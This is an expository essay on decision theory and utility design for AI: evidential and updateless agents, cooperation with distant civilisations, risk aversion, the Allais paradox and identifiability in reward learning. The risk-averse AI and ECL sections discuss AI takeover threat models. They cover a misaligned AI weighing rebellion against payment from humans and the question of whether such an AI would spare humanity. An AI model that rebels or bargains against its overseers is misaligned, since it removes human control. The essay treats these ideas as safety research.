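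An evidential agent may need it for the choice itself. Suppose the other player is a psychological twin who will almost certainly choose as the agent does. In the original game, the agent compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. In the altered game, it compares 0 with 1, so it defects. Now let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. In the original game, cooperating scores 3p and defecting scores p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p, so the agent cooperates if p is above 5/7, about 71%. In the altered game, cooperating scores 0 and defecting scores 2 − p, so the agent defects however similar the players are.

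Oesterheld uses a larger game of the same type, adapted from an article by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter. Each can cooperate, which gives every other participant $2, or defect, which gives the defector $5. A participant's payoff is therefore

5 (if they defect) + 2 × (the number of others who cooperate).

Each participant gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. The second term is nonstrategic, so a causal agent would defect with or without it. An evidential agent would cooperate if doing so raised its expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5. With 19 other participants, its estimate of each one's probability of cooperating would have to rise by about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter calls cooperation on this basis superrationality.

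### Updateless agents and branches that did not happen

An evidential agent can be worse off for learning something. Suppose it looks into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. It now knows what is there, so its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, and it takes both boxes. If the predictor foresaw all this, the box is empty. Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, a post on cooperation between distant civilisations, notes that people who use evidential decision theory can influence only things they haven't yet learned about, so information can make them lose power. (Influence here means giving evidence, without any causal effect.)

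Oesterheld describes the same difficulty in the letter game. A postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the answers tells a participant that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The participant's own choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so the participant defects. But the postal worker has been telling everyone similar things, and nearly all of them defect for the same reason. The predictions are partly self-fulfilling, and the participants would have earned more without them.

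Updateless decision theory avoids this. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best given its starting probabilities and keeps to it whatever it later observes. The policy can still call for different actions after different observations. For example, an updateless farm robot would plan to take its umbrella when the forecast was bad. In most situations, the plan matches what the agent would have chosen after updating.

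The counterfactual mugging is an exception. Omega, a trustworthy and almost perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, so Omega asks for the $100.

An agent that updates on tails gives heads a probability of 0. Paying costs it $100 and brings nothing in return, so it refuses, whether it follows causal or evidential decision theory. An updateless agent compares the policies using the probabilities from before the toss:

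EU(pay on tails) = 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

EU(refuse on tails) = 0.

The agent therefore pays. If the designer deleted the part of the utility function that covers what happens on heads, the policy of paying would be worth −50 and it would refuse.

Counterfactual mugging takes the question further than Newcomb's problem, where the million dollars are at least in a real box. The agent knows that the heads branch didn't happen and can't affect it, yet the value of that branch determines whether the agent hands over $100. A component of an updateless agent's additive utility function cancels only if the relevant feature has the same starting probability under every policy, including in branches that the agent has since ruled out.

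The obvious objection to paying is that it loses money. The agent knows that the coin landed tails and that no version of it will ever receive the $10,000. Oesterheld replies that, before the toss, anyone who could precommit to paying would do so, because this would be worth $4,950 on average. Instead of making a separate commitment for every situation of this kind, they could make a general one to do whatever they would have precommitted to, which amounts to becoming updateless.

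The reply doesn't fully answer someone who faces Omega without having precommitted. It may be rational to bind yourself to an act that would be irrational if you were free, just as causal decision theorists can recommend a disposition to take one box. Oesterheld mentions justifications that don't rely on precommitment, but considers them more complicated and less well established. The precommitment argument is more persuasive for designers, who choose how an AI will decide before most of the coins it meets have been tossed. If they expect predictors like Omega and care about the money in both branches, the reason for precommitting is also a reason to build an AI that pays.

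### Civilisations beyond causal contact

Oesterheld applies evidential reasoning to agents so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Many cosmological theories imply that the universe extends far beyond what we can observe, and perhaps infinitely. If so, it probably contains many other agents, some of whom reason about decisions much as we do. Each can sometimes help the others' values with little loss to its own. If choosing to help is evidence that similar agents elsewhere also choose to help, everyone can expect to gain. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, and writers now usually call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

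In one of his examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering but lives where little suffering remains. It can reduce suffering slightly more, which is worth 1 unit to itself and others with its values, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents with other values. Far away, another agent cares mainly about art and lives in a world with plenty of art but also a great deal of suffering that it could easily relieve. If the two agents reason alike, the first agent's decision to build the society is evidence that the second will relieve the suffering.

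Here the part of the utility function that covers an unreachable region changes what an agent does in its own world. The first agent gains from cooperation only because its utility function counts suffering in the other agent's world. If a designer deleted that part, the agent would have no reason to give up its 1 unit. The same problem would arise in Turner's two sealed halves if the AI there weren't a causal agent.

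Cooperation also requires that the others care about what happens here. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, a highly intelligent species in another universe who think a great deal about decision theory but care only about Namuhs. Since Namuhs couldn't exist under our laws of physics, we can do nothing for them. Agents must also have values that others can work out and someone can serve, and the exchange must leave everyone better off. They needn't be able to help each other directly, because an agent that helps someone who can't help it may still gain evidence that a third party will.

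### Which values to give an AI

If the argument works, a designer has to decide whether to give an AI values about distant regions and, if so, which. Oesterheld considers programming the AI directly with a compromise between the values of all the cooperating agents. This would go badly wrong if the theory were mistaken, because the AI would serve the values of extraterrestrials and nobody would do anything in return. He also considers giving the AI a suitable decision theory and letting it find the compromise itself. It could then correct its designers' mistakes, and stop cooperating if it discovered that there was nobody to cooperate with.

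Oesterheld thinks that an AI of this second kind probably still needs carefully chosen values, because although it would adopt the compromise whatever values it started with, those values help to determine the compromise. If m equally powerful civilisations don't cooperate, each determines the values of one AI. If they do cooperate, each has a 1/m share in the values of m AIs, so its total influence is the same.

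Finnveden restricts the argument to what he calls universe-wide values. If people with such values could have a large enough impact on distant regions, that impact would dominate their choice of action. He thinks future people or AIs will be better placed to act on ECL than we are, because they will know more about what other civilisations want and will be making immediate decisions about how to use the universe. One aim now would be to affect whether and how they act on ECL.

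This includes AIs that end up with values their makers didn't intend. An AI of this kind that accepted the reasoning might trade with distant civilisations and avoid conflict with them. It might also treat humans better, for instance by leaving them a solar system instead of killing them, but only if distant agents want civilisations like ours to survive more than they want whatever else the AI could do with the resources. Finnveden mentions trying to avoid spiteful AIs and those whose values rule out compromise. He thinks it is very difficult to tell which changes to benefit distant misaligned AIs would do more good than harm, and suggests it might be better if early AI systems didn't think about these topics until they and we are more competent.

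In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden tries to estimate how much the argument matters. Let v(i) be the value an agent gives to a benefit for civilisation i, compared with the same benefit for its own values, and let f be the average of v(i). Suppose the agent can benefit either its own values by x units or those of a random civilisation by 1 unit. If its choice has no bearing on what others do, it should help the random civilisation when f is greater than x.

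Now let c(i) be the probability that civilisation i makes the corresponding choice because of the evidential link, and otherwise acts independently. If the agent benefits its own values, the corresponding choices elsewhere are worth x · Σ c(i) · v(i) to it. If it helps a random civilisation, they are worth f · Σ c(i). The importance of helping a random civilisation therefore rises by a factor of

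Σ c(i) / Σ c(i) · v(i) = 1 + (b/a) · (1 − f)/f,

where a is the average link with other civilisations, weighted by how far they share the agent's values, and b is the average weighted by how far they don't. Finnveden guesses that f is about 18% and that b is a third of a. The factor is then about 2.5, and the agent should count a benefit to a random civilisation at about 45% of a benefit to itself, instead of 18%.

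Finnveden calls these numbers terrible and suspects that with more thought he would arrive at a factor between 1.5 and 10. The formula is more informative than the estimate. Civilisations with purely local values drop out of it because they have no corresponding choice to make, so their c(i) is 0. An agent that already cares a lot about other civilisations has an f close to 1, so ECL gives it little extra reason to help them. The estimate leaves out civilisations controlled by misaligned AIs, but Finnveden doubts that including them would more than double the result.

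### How strong the case for distant cooperation is

Most distant agents are probably nothing like us, so our choices may be very weak evidence about theirs. Oesterheld replies with an example in which 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all, but a billion do, and our cooperation makes each of those billion 1% more likely to cooperate. We can then expect 10 million more cooperators. Negative correlations could reduce the total, but he thinks these are unlikely to be common, because an agent would have to reason as we do and then do the opposite, which evolution is unlikely to favour.

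The calculation shows that a weak correlation can be enough, but not that one exists. When Hofstadter put a dilemma of this kind to friends and colleagues, 14 defected and six cooperated, and some of the cooperators had unrelated reasons, such as not wanting to appear in print as a defector. Oesterheld himself thinks people don't have strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life, and that those who take the argument seriously don't correlate strongly with the average person. Finnveden expects our choices to be weaker evidence about distant AIs than about evolved aliens, because an AI's mind and the decisions it faces probably differ more from ours.

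We also don't know what other civilisations value. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning an AI with a slightly wrong version of them could produce a nearly worthless future. If other species' values are also fragile, our attempts to help might benefit nobody. Oesterheld thinks this claim is too strong, and points out that we don't have to satisfy any particular species. A slightly wrong guess will still help somebody if the values of evolved agents lie close together, but it may help nobody if those values form small, widely separated clusters. He suggests using evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution to make better guesses, but this is weak evidence to build into an AI.

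The deepest disagreement is over evidential reasoning itself. A causal decision theorist can accept every claim about the size of the universe and the similarity of its inhabitants, and still see no reason to help them. A causal agent would precommit to cooperating with copies that someone will make of it tomorrow, because its commitment would cause the copies to cooperate. But distant civilisations aren't copies of its future self, so precommitment gives it no such reason to cooperate with them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of this research took place, does not currently treat ECL as a research priority, according to its *Overview* of the subject.

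### Finding out which theory an AI follows

This disagreement affects designers even if they don't accept ECL. Before dropping a component because it concerns something an AI can't influence, they should find out which decision theory the AI follows. They can then test the component with the probabilities the AI will use, as in the tables above for the boxes and the two dilemmas.

An AI's decision theory may be hard to establish. Oesterheld notes that it may result from choices about the AI's architecture, without anyone explicitly programming it. It may also change, as when a causal agent binds itself to cooperate with its future copies. If the agent and its copies were going to play the letter game, and the designer had deleted the term for the other players' cooperation, the agent would see no reason to bind itself. It would then lose the gains from cooperating, even though the deletion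 didn't change how it played a single game.

Leaving the component out is not a safe default for a designer who can't tell which decision theory an AI follows. Omitting it gives every state of the feature the same value, which can affect the choices of an evidential or updateless agent. Including it makes no difference to a causal agent's choices as long as the feature stays causally fixed and the utility function is additive. But an evidential agent would act on the values the designer assigned, so those values would have to be right.

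## When fixed outcomes matter because values do not simply add up

The cancellation proof covers utility functions that are sums, but a component can also drop out under a weaker condition. Suppose y is now the price of wheat, which the farm robot can't affect. A high price makes the farmer richer. It also makes a working robot more valuable, because a breakdown costs more when the crop is worth more. The utility function might then have the form

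U(x, y) = g(y) + h(y) · f(x), with h(y) always positive.

Here f(x) scores the robot's condition and load, g(y) is the value of the price itself, and h(y) is how much the robot's condition matters at that price. If the price is act-independent, and is also independent of x whichever act the robot takes, then

EU(a) = E[g(y)] + E[h(y)] · E[f(x)|a],

where E stands for an expected value. This is a positive multiple of E[f(x)|a] plus a constant, so the robot can choose by f alone. The additive case is h = 1.

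Unlike additive utility functions, this form requires x and y to be independent. Suppose the farmer needs the robot less on wet days, so h is 1 when it is dry and 0.5 when it rains. With the earlier numbers and a 0.3 chance of rain, taking the umbrella scores −2 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = −1.7, and leaving it scores −10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = −1.5, so the robot should leave it. If the robot used f alone, it would compare −2 with −3 and take the umbrella.

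### Utility independence

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who developed much of the theory of decisions with several objectives, call x utility-independent of y if preferences among gambles on x stay the same at every fixed level of y. This condition is equivalent to the formula above because U is a utility function over x alone at each fixed y, and utility functions that rank gambles the same way can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant, here h(y) and g(y).

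Comparing sure outcomes isn't enough to test whether fixed outcomes matter, because it leaves out gambles. In the sense used in *Separability*, the future is separable from the past if ranking futures gives the same order as ranking whole worlds, whatever the past was like. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains Gérard Debreu's 1960 theorem, which also leaves out gambles. The theorem states, in essence, that complete and transitive preferences over three or more features have an additive representation exactly when the ranking of any two outcomes never depends on the features they share.

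The same notes give the example of someone whose utility is their wealth multiplied by their height. This person ranks gambles on wealth by expected wealth, however tall they are, so wealth is utility-independent of height. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, ln(wealth) + ln(height), and keeps all sure outcomes in the same order. But someone whose utility is this sum would turn down some gambles that the first person accepts.

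### How a fixed background changes a gamble

Suppose an AI's utility is ln(w + x), where x is the amount its action adds and w is a background amount it can't change. More x is better at every w, so the AI ranks sure amounts of x the same way whatever w is. It now has to choose between a sure 40 and an even chance of 100 or 0.

| Fixed background w | Sure 40 | Even chance of 100 or 0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
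| 10 | 3.91 | 3.50 | Sure 40 |
| 80 | 4.79 | 4.79 | Either |
| 1,000 | 6.947 | 6.955 | Gamble |

At w = 10, losing the gamble leaves the AI with a total of 10 instead of 50. At w = 1,000, it leaves the AI with 1,000 instead of 1,040, which hardly matters on a logarithmic scale. A designer who omitted w therefore could not predict which option the AI should take.

If the background is uncertain, knowing its average isn't enough either. Suppose w is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000, for an average of 505. If w were fixed at 505, the AI would gamble. But with w uncertain, the sure 40 has an expected utility of 5.43 and the gamble 5.23, so the AI takes the sure 40.

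Two kinds of utility function escape the effect. If utility is simply w + x, the AI compares w + 40 with w + 50 and always gambles. The other is the exponential function 1 − e^(−α(w + x)), where a larger α means more risk aversion. It can be rewritten as

(1 − e^(−αw)) + e^(−αw) · (1 − e^(−αx)),

which has the form g(w) + h(w) · f(x). With α = 0.01, the sure 40 has an f of 0.330 and the gamble has 0.316, so the AI takes the sure 40 at every fixed w.

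### Risk-averse AIs

The choice between 40 and the gamble comes from a 2026 paper by Thornley and MacAskill, published by the research organisation Forethought. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes that developers train AIs to be risk-averse about resources, in case the AIs turn out to have the wrong goals. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would rebel unless humans offered it more than half the universe. A risk-averse AI might settle for a small payment. If its utility function is exponential with α = 0.01, and it assigns a 51% probability to humans keeping their promise, an offer of about $394 is enough, or about 10 cents a day spread over time.

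Thornley and MacAskill recommend the exponential function largely because background risk doesn't affect it. An AI with logarithmic utility might take safe payments while it was poor and start gambling once it had saved enough. The exponential function also makes training easier, because trainers can tell whether the AI is showing the right degree of risk aversion without knowing how much wealth it thinks it has or whether it counts its copies' resources as its own.

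Their main proposal counts the AI's own wealth, meaning its net worth plus the present value of its expected future payments. If an AI had logarithmic utility over the whole world's wealth instead, w would be so large that the AI would be almost risk-neutral about any ordinary payment. With an exponential function, counting the world's wealth instead of the AI's own doesn't change the AI's choice about a gamble, as long as the rest of the world's wealth is independent of the AI's act and the gamble's result.

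That condition can fail. In an appendix, Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that is risk-averse about the value of the world, which it measures as the number of blue paperclips minus red ones. With α = 0.01, a world with 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones has a utility of about −485 million, while no number of blue paperclips can raise utility above 1. The AI would therefore give up a near-certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that world.

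Now suppose there is a 20% chance of this catastrophe, and a successful rebellion would prevent it. The designer can no longer ignore the catastrophe, because the AI can influence whether it happens. Rebelling has a 50% chance of success, so it cuts the risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates, it has a 51% chance of receiving $394, which it can use to make 394 blue paperclips even if the catastrophe happens. Cooperating therefore leaves a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe without the money and a 10.2% chance of a catastrophe with it, which this utility function treats as only about 2% as bad. The AI narrowly prefers to cooperate, though slightly different probabilities would reverse that preference.

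Immunity to background risk also has a drawback. Suppose an AI can take a sure 40 a hundred times, or take the gamble a hundred times with independent results. The gambles bring in 5,000 on average, with less than a 2% chance of totaling under 4,000. An AI with the exponential function and α = 0.01 still prefers the sure 4,000. Thornley and MacAskill count this consistency as an advantage because it protects the AI's risk aversion from an argument by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson. He points out that many copies of a risk-averse agent might all agree to gamble, since each prefers the world in which they all do. An AI with exponential utility doesn't prefer that world. A developer may want this for safety, but it would be a strange way to value something like lives saved.

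### Egyptologists and the decision to have a child

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average welfare. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, whether to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit raised this objection in the 1980s, and philosophers now call it the Egyptology objection.

Imagine a small world in which 80 people have an average welfare of 50, and 20 ancient Egyptians lived before them. A couple can have a child whose welfare will be 52, without affecting anyone else.

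| Egyptians' average welfare | Overall average without the child | Overall average with the child |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44 | 44.08 |
| 80 | 56 | 55.96 |

The couple should have the child if the Egyptians lived badly, but not if they lived well. Yet the child's life is the same in both cases, and nothing can now change how well the Egyptians lived. Under total utilitarianism, which adds up welfare, the child is an improvement of 52 either way.

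People who raise the objection hold that if someone exists with the same welfare whichever option we take, their welfare should make no difference to which option is better. Ranking options by total welfare meets this requirement, and so does ranking them by total welfare minus a fixed amount for each person.

One reply is that the requirement begs the question against anyone who cares about how welfare is distributed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise about a person who wants everyone in their group of four friends to have equal amounts of pleasure. This person would rather have 2 units than 8 if the other three each have 2, but would rather have 8 than 2 if the others each have 8. The others' pleasure is fixed in each comparison, but it still matters to someone who values equality. An average utilitarian can similarly answer that a child's effect on average welfare depends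 on everyone else's welfare. They can add that total utilitarianism has its own problems, such as implying that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

The second reply undermines the claim that the requirement has no drawbacks, but it doesn't make the Egyptians seem any more relevant to the couple. Restricting the average to people alive now or later would exclude the Egyptians, but distant aliens could affect the average in the same way.

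For many practical purposes, an AI with this utility function could ignore past welfare. If a choice doesn't change how many people will exist, the average is a sum of past and future welfare divided by a fixed number, so past welfare cancels when the AI compares its options. The AI could therefore ignore the Egyptians when deciding how to treat a disease, as long as its choice didn't affect the size of the population, but not when deciding how many people to create. If its designer deleted them from the function, the AI would compare the child's welfare of 52 with an average of 50 and favour having the child, even if the Egyptians' welfare had been 80.

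### When background uncertainty settles the choice

Choosing between the sure 40 and the gamble requires a utility function, but some choices don't. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Anyone who prefers more to less should take the dominant option, however risk-averse they are. Neither the sure 40 nor the gamble dominates the other, because the first is more likely to bring at least 40 and the second is more likely to bring 100.

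Uncertainty about a background can change this. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) proves that if X has a higher expected value than Y, then X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z for some independent background Z. Suppose, for example, that the background is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance that it is more than d away from zero is e^(−d/250).

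| Total of at least | Sure 40 | Gamble | Sure 40 plus background | Gamble plus background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | 100% | 100% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 57.4% | 58.2% |
| 40 | 100% | 50% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| 100 | 0% | 50% | 39.3% | 41.8% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 7.9% | 8.4% |

With the background included, the gamble is more likely than the other option to reach any given total. This is because the background spreads the possible totals of both options so widely that the difference between 0 and 40 matters less than the gamble's higher average.

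The background need not be enormous. Pomatto and colleagues consider an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10. A background with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough to make this gamble dominate doing nothing, and many people face risks of that size from unemployment or house prices. But the background must have thick tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values doesn't fall too quickly. Their example is a mixture that gives 99% weight to a bell curve and 1% to a distribution with thicker tails. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable background exists, not that any large background will do.

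The exponential function is immune to background risk only if the expected utility of the background is finite, so the result does not contradict that immunity. With α = 0.01, an agent prefers the sure 40 at every fixed background, yet the gamble dominates when the background is uncertain. As that background gets worse, the exponential function falls faster than the probability does, so both options have an expected utility of minus infinity and the formula doesn't rank them. An AI's own wealth probably meets the finiteness requirement, since there is a limit to how much it can lose, but the value of the whole universe may not.

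Christian Tarsney, who reached related results independently at about the same time, applied them to ethics. Someone who wants to do good is uncertain how much value the rest of the universe contains, and Tarsney argues that this uncertainty can serve as the background. A person who accepts only that they should reject dominated options would then often have to choose the option with the highest expected value. They could still refuse a tiny chance of an astronomically large payoff, because dominance wouldn't settle that choice unless the background uncertainty were even larger.

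Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) uses background uncertainty against people who always refuse such tiny chances. He argues that their choices must depend on their beliefs about distant events they can't affect, as in the Egyptology objection. They may also have to make judgements that they know they would reject if they learned more. In the example above, someone might take the sure 40 if they knew the background, whatever it was, but dominance requires them to gamble while they are uncertain. If they could learn the background by studying an ancient civilisation, they would know in advance that the research would change their mind.

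This uncomfortable position depends on the unbounded background. If all the expected utilities are finite, an expected-utility maximiser who would take the sure 40 at every possible background will also take it when unsure which background is actual, because averaging can't reverse a preference that holds in every case. A defender of risk aversion can therefore avoid Wilkinson's second problem by using a bounded utility function, though their choices may still depend on the background.

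### Valuing only the difference one makes

The designer could remove the background by applying the AI's utility function only to the difference between what happens and what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. For a risk-neutral AI, this subtracts the same expected amount from every option, so its choices stay the same. A risk-averse AI would no longer have to estimate how well the Egyptians lived or how much value other galaxies contain.

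Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024) object in *On the desire to make a difference* that combining risk aversion with a concern for the difference one makes leads to preferences that violate stochastic dominance. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit the north or the south of a farming district, and an AI can open a sluice.

| Act | Harvest after a northern storm | Harvest after a southern storm |
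|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Open the sluice | 110 | 10 |

Opening the sluice gives an even chance of 110 or 10, and doing nothing gives an even chance of 100 or 0, so opening it stochastically dominates. But the difference the AI makes by opening it is +110 if doing nothing would have given 0, and −90 if doing nothing would have given 100. With the exponential function and α = 0.01, an AI that values only this difference scores opening the sluice at about −0.40 and doing nothing at 0, so it leaves the sluice closed to avoid the risk of making things worse.

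They also object that such preferences lead to a strong form of collective defeat, in which agents who all follow their preferences get a worse result than if they had all done otherwise. Imagine 100 AIs that can each take a sure 40 or a lottery ticket, where exactly 50 of the 100 tickets pay 100. Each AI sees an even chance that its ticket will make a difference of 100 or 0 and, being averse to that risk, takes the sure 40, so the total is 4,000. If they had all taken tickets, the total would have been 5,000 for certain.

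Greaves and colleagues think true benevolence is fundamentally a desire that the world be better. They don't think a concern for making a difference is always inconsistent with it, but their objections are strong reasons not to use such a concern to simplify a benevolent AI's utility function. The objections are weaker against Thornley and MacAskill's proposal, in which risk aversion is a safety measure and needn't represent what is good. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest paying AIs so that they act as if they were risk-neutral about somebody else's wealth, much as hedge funds use bonuses to get cautious traders to take risks. The 100 AIs might all take tickets if their pay depended in the right way on the group's total.

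The ranking of options can also depend on the baseline they are compared with. Robert (2023), in *Expected comparative utility theory*, discusses theories that compare an option with the best result available in each state of the world. If that result can come from the option itself, every option has the same baseline and the ranking matches expected utility. Robert instead compares each option with the best of the others, so the baseline can differ between options. This theory agrees with expected utility when there are two options, but not always when there are more.

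In Robert's example, Alice is going for a walk and can choose from five combinations of rain gear and shoes. Their utilities are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on a sunny day and 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 on a rainy day. Sun and rain are equally likely, so each combination has an expected utility of 6. The first combination's utility is 8 less than that of its best alternative in sun and 2 more in rain, an average difference of −3. The last also averages −3, while the middle three average −4. Robert therefore recommends dressing fully for rain or fully for sun, and admits that this may seem counterintuitive.

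### Prizes that are the same either way

All these calculations assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Some people don't, and for them an outcome can affect the choice even if it is the same under every option. The best-known example is the Allais paradox, which uses a draw from 100 lottery tickets.

| Choice | Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
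| First | A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| First | B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second | C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Second | D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people choose B over A but C over D. In each choice, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under both lotteries, so they cancel out in an expected utility calculation. The remaining tickets offer the same options in both choices, so anyone who picks B should also pick D. People who pick B and C let a prize they can't influence affect their decision.

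They violate a principle that decision theorists call separability. Here it applies to states of the world, whereas in the examples about wealth and equality it applied to features of a single outcome. Johanna Thoma, in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), argues that rationality doesn't require separability. She considers Peter Hammond's defence of it, which relies on choices made after some of the uncertainty has gone. Suppose Frieda prefers B and C, but chooses only after she learns that the ticket is between 90 and 100. Both choices are now between a sure $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. If Frieda takes the sure million both times, she follows plan D, although she preferred C at the start. She would even pay to bind herself to C in advance, and so lose money she could have kept.

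Thoma replies with a dilemma about what Frieda ultimately wants. If her attitudes to uncertain prospects are among her ends, she will choose as Hammond predicts, but nobody can show that she is irrational, because she takes the prospect she likes best at each point. If she cares only about outcomes and sees prospects just as means to them, paying to bind herself would be irrational, but she can avoid it without giving up her preference for B and C. Thoma doesn't choose between these views, but on either one the cancellation proof no longer covers every rational agent. A designer therefore needs to know that an AI maximises expected utility before relying on the proof.

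### Outcomes of acts not taken

Another explanation of the Allais pattern is that people dislike regret, so they care what they would have received from the lottery they turned down. An agent also cannot influence what would have followed from an act it did not take. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) study utility functions that cover these outcomes. For example, a doctor might think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let a patient die when the drug would have saved them.

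Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil used an example about Russian roulette to criticise utility functions that depend on what would have happened under the other choice. A player chooses between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. The utility function gives 1 point for surviving with the first gun when the second would have killed the player, and 0.5 points for surviving with the second when the first would have killed them. If the two results are independent, the first gun has an expected score of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the second has an expected score of 0.5 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42, so the function ranks the more dangerous gun higher.

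Koch and colleagues agree that this is absurd for roulette, but apply the same numbers to a bail hearing. Suppose 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest if a judge released them, and 6/7 would if the judge imposed cash bail. Assuming independence as before, bail prevents rearrest for about 14% of defendants and causes it for about 12%. A judge who minds causing harm much more than failing to prevent it could reasonably choose release. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, provided that the outcomes include what would have happened under every act. Critics found violations because they described outcomes only by what actually happens.

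The expected value of such a utility function is hard to learn from data, because nobody observes the same defendant both released and on bail. Additive functions are the exception. An additive function scores what each act would have led to separately and sums the scores, so its expected value depends only on how often each act succeeds, which a suitable experiment can measure. The roulette function isn't additive, because its points depend on both guns' results together.

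With two options, an additive function always ranks acts the same way as some ordinary utility function. Suppose a doctor values a treatment at its result minus half the result the other treatment would have had. If the two results are y₁ and y₂, this value equals 1.5 times the chosen treatment's result minus 0.5 × (y₁ + y₂). The last term is the same for both treatments, so the doctor can just choose the more successful one. The term may matter if the doctor is choosing between two hospitals with different patients, because y₁ + y₂ may differ between them.

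With three or more options, the equivalence can fail. Suppose the first treatment scores y₁ − y₂, because the doctor would regret passing over the second, while the second and third score y₂ and y₃. If the first saves 80% of patients and the third saves 60%, the doctor prefers the first to the third only if the second would save fewer than 20%. So the doctor has to know how well the second treatment would have worked even when comparing only the other two.

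## What human choices reveal about features nobody could change

Any part of a person's utility function that makes no difference to their choices can't be inferred from those choices. So if an AI learns people's values by watching what they do, it can't learn how much they care about things that none of them could affect.

### A gardener who can't control the sun

Suppose a gardener decides each morning how many cans of water to give the flower beds. Their utility function is f(water) + k · sun, where sun is 1 on a sunny day and 0 on a cloudy one. An observer wants to find k, the weight the gardener puts on sunshine. These are the gardener's scores on a sunny day for three possible weights:

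| Cans of water | k = 0 | k = 10 | k = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 1 | 3 | 13 | −7 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | −7 |

The gardener uses two cans whether they love sunshine, hate it or don't care, and watching them for another thousand mornings wouldn't help. Their mistakes don't help either. Researchers often assume that people choose noisily, taking each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. The gardener then uses two cans with probability

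e^(4+k) / (e^k + 2e^(3+k) + e^(4+k)).

Every term contains a factor of e^k, which cancels and leaves 57% for any k.

Sunshine may still affect the best choice, as rain does with the umbrella. The observer might see the gardener use three cans of water on sunny days and one on cloudy days, but the gardener might be making the most of sunshine they love or protecting the beds from sunshine they hate. Their choices show how the amounts of water compare on each kind of day, and adding the same number to every sunny-day utility wouldn't change those comparisons. The observer therefore can't learn the weight on sunshine from these choices as long as sunshine enters the utility function as a separate term, even if the rest of the function isn't additive.

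### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published some of the first algorithms for it in 2000, knew that more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the early algorithms looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the others by the largest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but it can't find the gardener's k, because two cans beat the next-best amount by 1 whatever k is.

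Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described a large family of undetectable changes in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γ · Φ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s', where γ is the discount factor. Over an endless sequence of states, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The agent didn't choose the starting state, so this change, called potential shaping, leaves the best policy as it was.

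The gardener's weight on sunshine is closely related to a shaping term. Let V(y) be the gardener's expected total discounted reward from sunshine when today's weather is y. Today's reward from sunshine is then V(y) − γ · E[V(y')], where y' is tomorrow's weather. This is the shaping term for a potential of −V, averaged over tomorrow's weather. The averaging is harmless because the gardener can't change the odds.

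Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function different kinds of data fail to detect, even in unlimited amounts. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would pin it down. Four of their results are relevant here, all for people who choose or compare noisily in the way described above:

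| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| The probability of each action in every state | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the average |
| Observed behaviour from the usual starting states | The same changes, and any change to the rewards for events that can't be reached from those states |
| Comparisons of whole histories from the usual starting states | Potential shaping that gives all the starting states the same potential, and any change to the rewards for unreachable events |
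| Comparisons of any possible stretches of history | Only changes to the rewards for impossible events |

We can ask someone to compare a stretch of history that starts in sunshine with one that starts under cloud. The gardener never faces that choice in the garden, so the comparisons in the last row identify much more than behaviour does.

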